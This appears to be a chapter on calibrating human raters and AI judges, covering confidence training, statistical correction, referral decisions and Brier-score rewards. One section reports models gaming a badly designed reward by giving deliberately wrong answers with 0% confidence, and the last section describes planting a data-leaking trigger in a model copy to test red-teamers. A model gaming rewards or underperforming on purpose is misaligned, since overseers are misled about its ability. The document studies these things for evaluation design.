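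The best evidence on training comes from the early years of the forecasting tournament that Chang and colleagues later used to test accountability. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training warned people about overconfidence and taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before. It also tested their knowledge, asked how sure they were of each answer and showed them how accurate they had been.

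| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit showed no sign of fading over the nine-month season. About two thirds of the improvement came from lower confidence and the rest from better forecasts. Teams mainly improved accuracy.

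Even the untrained volunteers working alone were only about four points overconfident, compared with an average of nine in an earlier review of other studies. They received a flat payment for taking part, regardless of their accuracy. They saw their Brier scores regularly, and a leaderboard ranked them. Everyone had this feedback, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. Volunteers with three years of experience did no better than newcomers, so practice with feedback doesn't seem to have gradually taught them calibration. The volunteers were also unusually well educated and keen, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts.

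Some overconfidence remained at the extremes. Forecasters claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those. An employer might therefore ask raters to recheck any judgment they mark as 100% certain.

Older training studies are less encouraging. Moore and colleagues cite one that gave people 45 minutes of training followed by 22 hour-long test sessions, and another with six two-hour sessions. Both produced some benefit, but it faded and carried over poorly to other tasks. Training can also overcorrect. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, Kelly and Mandel (2024) found that training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks.

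An hour of training for the twelve raters costs twelve hours of wages, so it is easy to try. The evidence for such training comes from forecasters. The practice items should be AI answers like the ones the raters judge, each followed immediately by the right verdict and the reason for it. Six raters could take the course a month before the others so that the employer can compare the two groups. A rater who has seen the answer to a gold item can't be tested on it again, so the employer needs a separate supply for measurement.

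### Thinking of reasons to be wrong

Another option is to ask raters for a reason their verdict might be wrong. In a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered general-knowledge questions and then wrote a reason for their answer, a reason against it or both. Only writing a reason against it made their confidence more appropriate. This fits the experiment in which students became more confident when they expected to explain their answers to a professor, probably because they had prepared arguments for those answers.

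The rating form could therefore ask "What would make this verdict wrong?" before it asks for a probability. Answering takes perhaps half a minute, and the question needs no gold items. However, participants in the 1980 experiment weren't judging fluent AI text, and a rater who doesn't know enough to see the flaw may not have a good answer.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

The employer can also correct the raters' confidence statistically after they report it. In temperature scaling, the employer converts each probability to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), divides by a constant and converts the result back to a probability. A constant of about 2.6 changes 90% to 70%, 80% to 63% and 60% to 54%. Temperature scaling keeps the items in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not resolution.

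Fifty gold items are too few to correct one rater precisely, so her correction should also use the team's average accuracy. Suppose that average is 78%, raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, and she scores 70%, with a standard error of 6.5 points. The best estimate of her accuracy weights her score by 5²/(5² + 6.5²), or 37%, and the team's average by 63%, which gives 75%. If she scored 70% on 400 items, the estimate would be about 71%.

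A correction that works on one kind of item may fail on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this on AI judges (language models that assess other models' answers) by fitting corrections on one task, such as maths, and applying them to another, such as summarising. Platt scaling, which rescales the log-odds and shifts them by a constant, made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling, which only rescales them, did so in 13% of cases, and in 9% when it was fitted on just 16 labelled items from the new task. Much of the improvement from 34% to 9% therefore came from using the simpler method.

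Most of these judges were small models, and each test used only 24 items, so some of the harm was noise. Still, an employer would be wise to use a simple correction and recheck it when a rater moves from chemistry to law. Raters may also adapt to the correction. Someone who learns that her employer reads her 90% as 70% might start writing 99%. The tests of AI judges didn't measure this risk, which is specific to people.

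### Choosing which verdicts to refer

The employer can use corrected confidence to decide which verdicts need a specialist. Suppose a wrong verdict costs £50 and a specialist, who is always right, costs £10 per item. Referral is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 10/50, so the employer should refer any verdict with less than 80% confidence. If the employer relied on the evaluator's reported 90%, he would accept a verdict that he should refer, because her true chance of being right is 70%.

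Ten of her verdicts contain three mistakes on average, which would cost £150. Better calibration alone would lead her to refer all ten, which costs £100 and saves £50. If her confidence also showed which three were wrong, she could refer only those for £30, so better resolution would save a further £70.

Correcting confidence scores can make results worse if the employer applies a fixed threshold without checking the effect. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a judge's verdict was accepted only if its confidence was at least 50%, and abstaining carried a fixed penalty. Platt scaling pushed so many scores below 50% that the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

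Raters also need a way to decline items, because they may know things that the numbers don't capture. Raters who skip an item should mark on the form whether they are unsure, lack the expertise or have run out of time, and they should be paid for the time they spent. The forecasting tournament instead gave people who skipped a question the median score of those who answered. Under that rule, answering pays off only for people who beat the median, so the rule depends on people knowing how they compare with others. On the whole, forecasters ranked their own expertise below average, so some may have skipped questions they should have answered. Neither the skip form nor the median rule has been tested on evaluators.

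### How well calibrated AI judges are

Some of the referrals could go to an AI judge instead of a specialist. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) argues for having cheap models handle clear cases and people handle uncertain ones. This works only if the judge is more likely to be right when it is more confident.

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models whether statements were faithful to their sources and how sure they were. A second prompt warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and told it to argue for both answers before deciding. The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

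| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, ordinary prompt | Calibration error, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7 points | 9.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1 points | 3.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2 points | 8.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1 points | 11.2 points |

The warning accounted for nearly all of the effect on calibration. Arguing both sides made almost no difference on its own, whereas writing down contrary reasons does make a difference in people. Newer models kept their accuracy under the second prompt, while older ones lost about two points.

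A warning like this presumably lowers confidence whether or not the model needs it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four kinds of question it tested, so the warning might make that model's calibration worse. The employer should measure an AI judge's calibration on gold items before using the warning, just as it would with a human rater.

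ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without inside knowledge. The best models had Brier scores of 0.103, and the one human volunteer had 0.105. Five models did worse than someone guessing at random and reporting 25%. The near tie at the top is a little misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right, so reporting 82.7% every time would already have scored 0.143. The volunteer got only 70.5% right, and the same approach would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore did much more to improve the score than Gemini's did.

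Like people, AI judges tend to be most overconfident on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that eleven models from 2025 and earlier averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but were underconfident on the easiest tests. Applying the same correction to every item would therefore worsen calibration on some of them.

AI judges tend to understate how much people disagree on matters of taste. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) compared models with a human panel on 24 pairs of visualisations. Leading models were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 of the pairs, while a perfectly calibrated predictor would have been more certain on about 11. Agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question is not a reliable substitute for calibrated confidence either. In *When LLMs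 Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1, now an old model, was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed.

### Training models with scoring rules

Proper scoring rules have a much better record with models than with people. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked the information needed to answer them. Ordinary training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They reduced this reward by the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome.

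| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Resolution (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions, ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 0.50 |
| Similar questions, reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 3 points | 0.69 |
| New tasks, ordinary reward | 53.9% | 46 points | 0.50 |
| New tasks, reward with Brier score | 56.2% | 21 points | 0.68 |

The new reward nearly eliminated miscalibration on similar questions. It also made the model's confidence somewhat useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones (an AUC of 0.50 means it is no use for this). On new tasks, the calibration error halved but was still large.

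A bonus works only if the rater notices it, understands it and cares about it, and 80 pence a month gives her little reason to. Training a model requires none of this, because the reward directly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each change can be tiny because training repeats the process over thousands of graded answers. A rater who gets two gold items a day would need about 40 years to get through 20,000.

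The same approach works for judges. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used a Brier reward to train models to predict how people's preferences would split, and these models were better calibrated than models that were only prompted carefully. The training data needed only one human choice per item, rather than ratings from a panel. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score without reinforcement learning, by directly adjusting the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence level.

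Training will also exploit a badly designed reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer, minus k times the squared gap. A model with probability p of being right that reports it honestly expects:

p − k × p(1 − p)

With k = 1, the expected score is p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always scores higher. With k = 2, it is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between zero and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so on hard questions the model scores higher by giving one than by trying to answer correctly.

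Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found models doing this. On the hardest questions in one dataset, a model got 21.0% right when trained only for right answers, 20.3% with k = 1, and 9.6% with k = 2. When the researchers rewarded confidence alone, accuracy fell to almost zero, and some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The accuracy loss with k = 2 varied a lot between datasets, with hardly any on one set of maths problems.

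An employer who pays raters for both verdicts and confidence should pay at least as much for a right answer as the maximum confidence payment, wherever raters can enter an answer they know is wrong. If the confidence payment is worth up to £1, for example, a right answer should earn at least another £1.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to abstention. In a quiz that deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, the confidence threshold for answering is t. If the quiz draws t at random, with low values more likely than high ones, and a model answers whenever its stated confidence is above t, its average score is exactly the reward with k = 1. Training a model to report calibrated confidence can therefore be equivalent to training it to abstain at many different thresholds at once.

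### Planted failures for red-teamers

A red-teamer's work has no answer key, because nobody knows how many failures she missed. The employer can create one by planting failures. For example, developers could train a copy of the model to reveal private data when a request includes a particular kind of excuse, then ask her to test the copy.

Suppose she finds 12 of 20 planted failures. Her detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. In the earlier example, which assumed the same rate, a search that found nothing lowered the chance of a serious flaw from 50% to 29%. Given the margin of error, the remaining chance could be anywhere from about 16% to 38%. Twenty planted failures are enough to show that a clean report is far from proof of safety, but too few to estimate the remaining risk precisely.

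The estimate also assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as real ones. Developers may plant the kinds of failure they already know about, and red-teamers may find these more easily. A second method uses the overlap between two teams' findings instead of planted failures. If one team finds 12 real failures, another finds 10, and 6 failures appear in both sets, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain undiscovered. But if both teams tend to find the same easy failures, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

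To measure calibration, the employer needs some copies with no planted failure. After each session, the red-teamer states the probability that the copy contains a failure she hasn't found, and the employer compares her estimates with the truth. Michael and colleagues similarly asked AI judges how likely each answer was to be right, when about half the answers were deliberately false. On average, the judges overestimated how likely the answers were to be right.

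The share of copies with a planted flaw can also skew a red-teamer's estimates. If half of them have one, she may learn to expect flaws at that rate. Suppose she finds nothing and reports a 30% chance that she missed one. If only one in ten real systems has such a flaw, her estimate after the same search should be about 4.5%. The employer should tell her the planting rate and adjust her estimates before applying them to real systems.

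With planted failures, an employer can also pay for searches that find nothing. The employer can pay an hourly wage plus a small bonus for accurate probabilities on the planted and clean copies, so that a red-teamer who honestly reports "probably safe" earns as much as one who honestly reports a flaw. It can also keep paying bounties for real failures. The evidence for planting comes from the use of gold items (tasks with known answers) in other kinds of work and from tests of AI judges, so an employer should try it on a few red-teamers before relying on their probabilities for a release decision.
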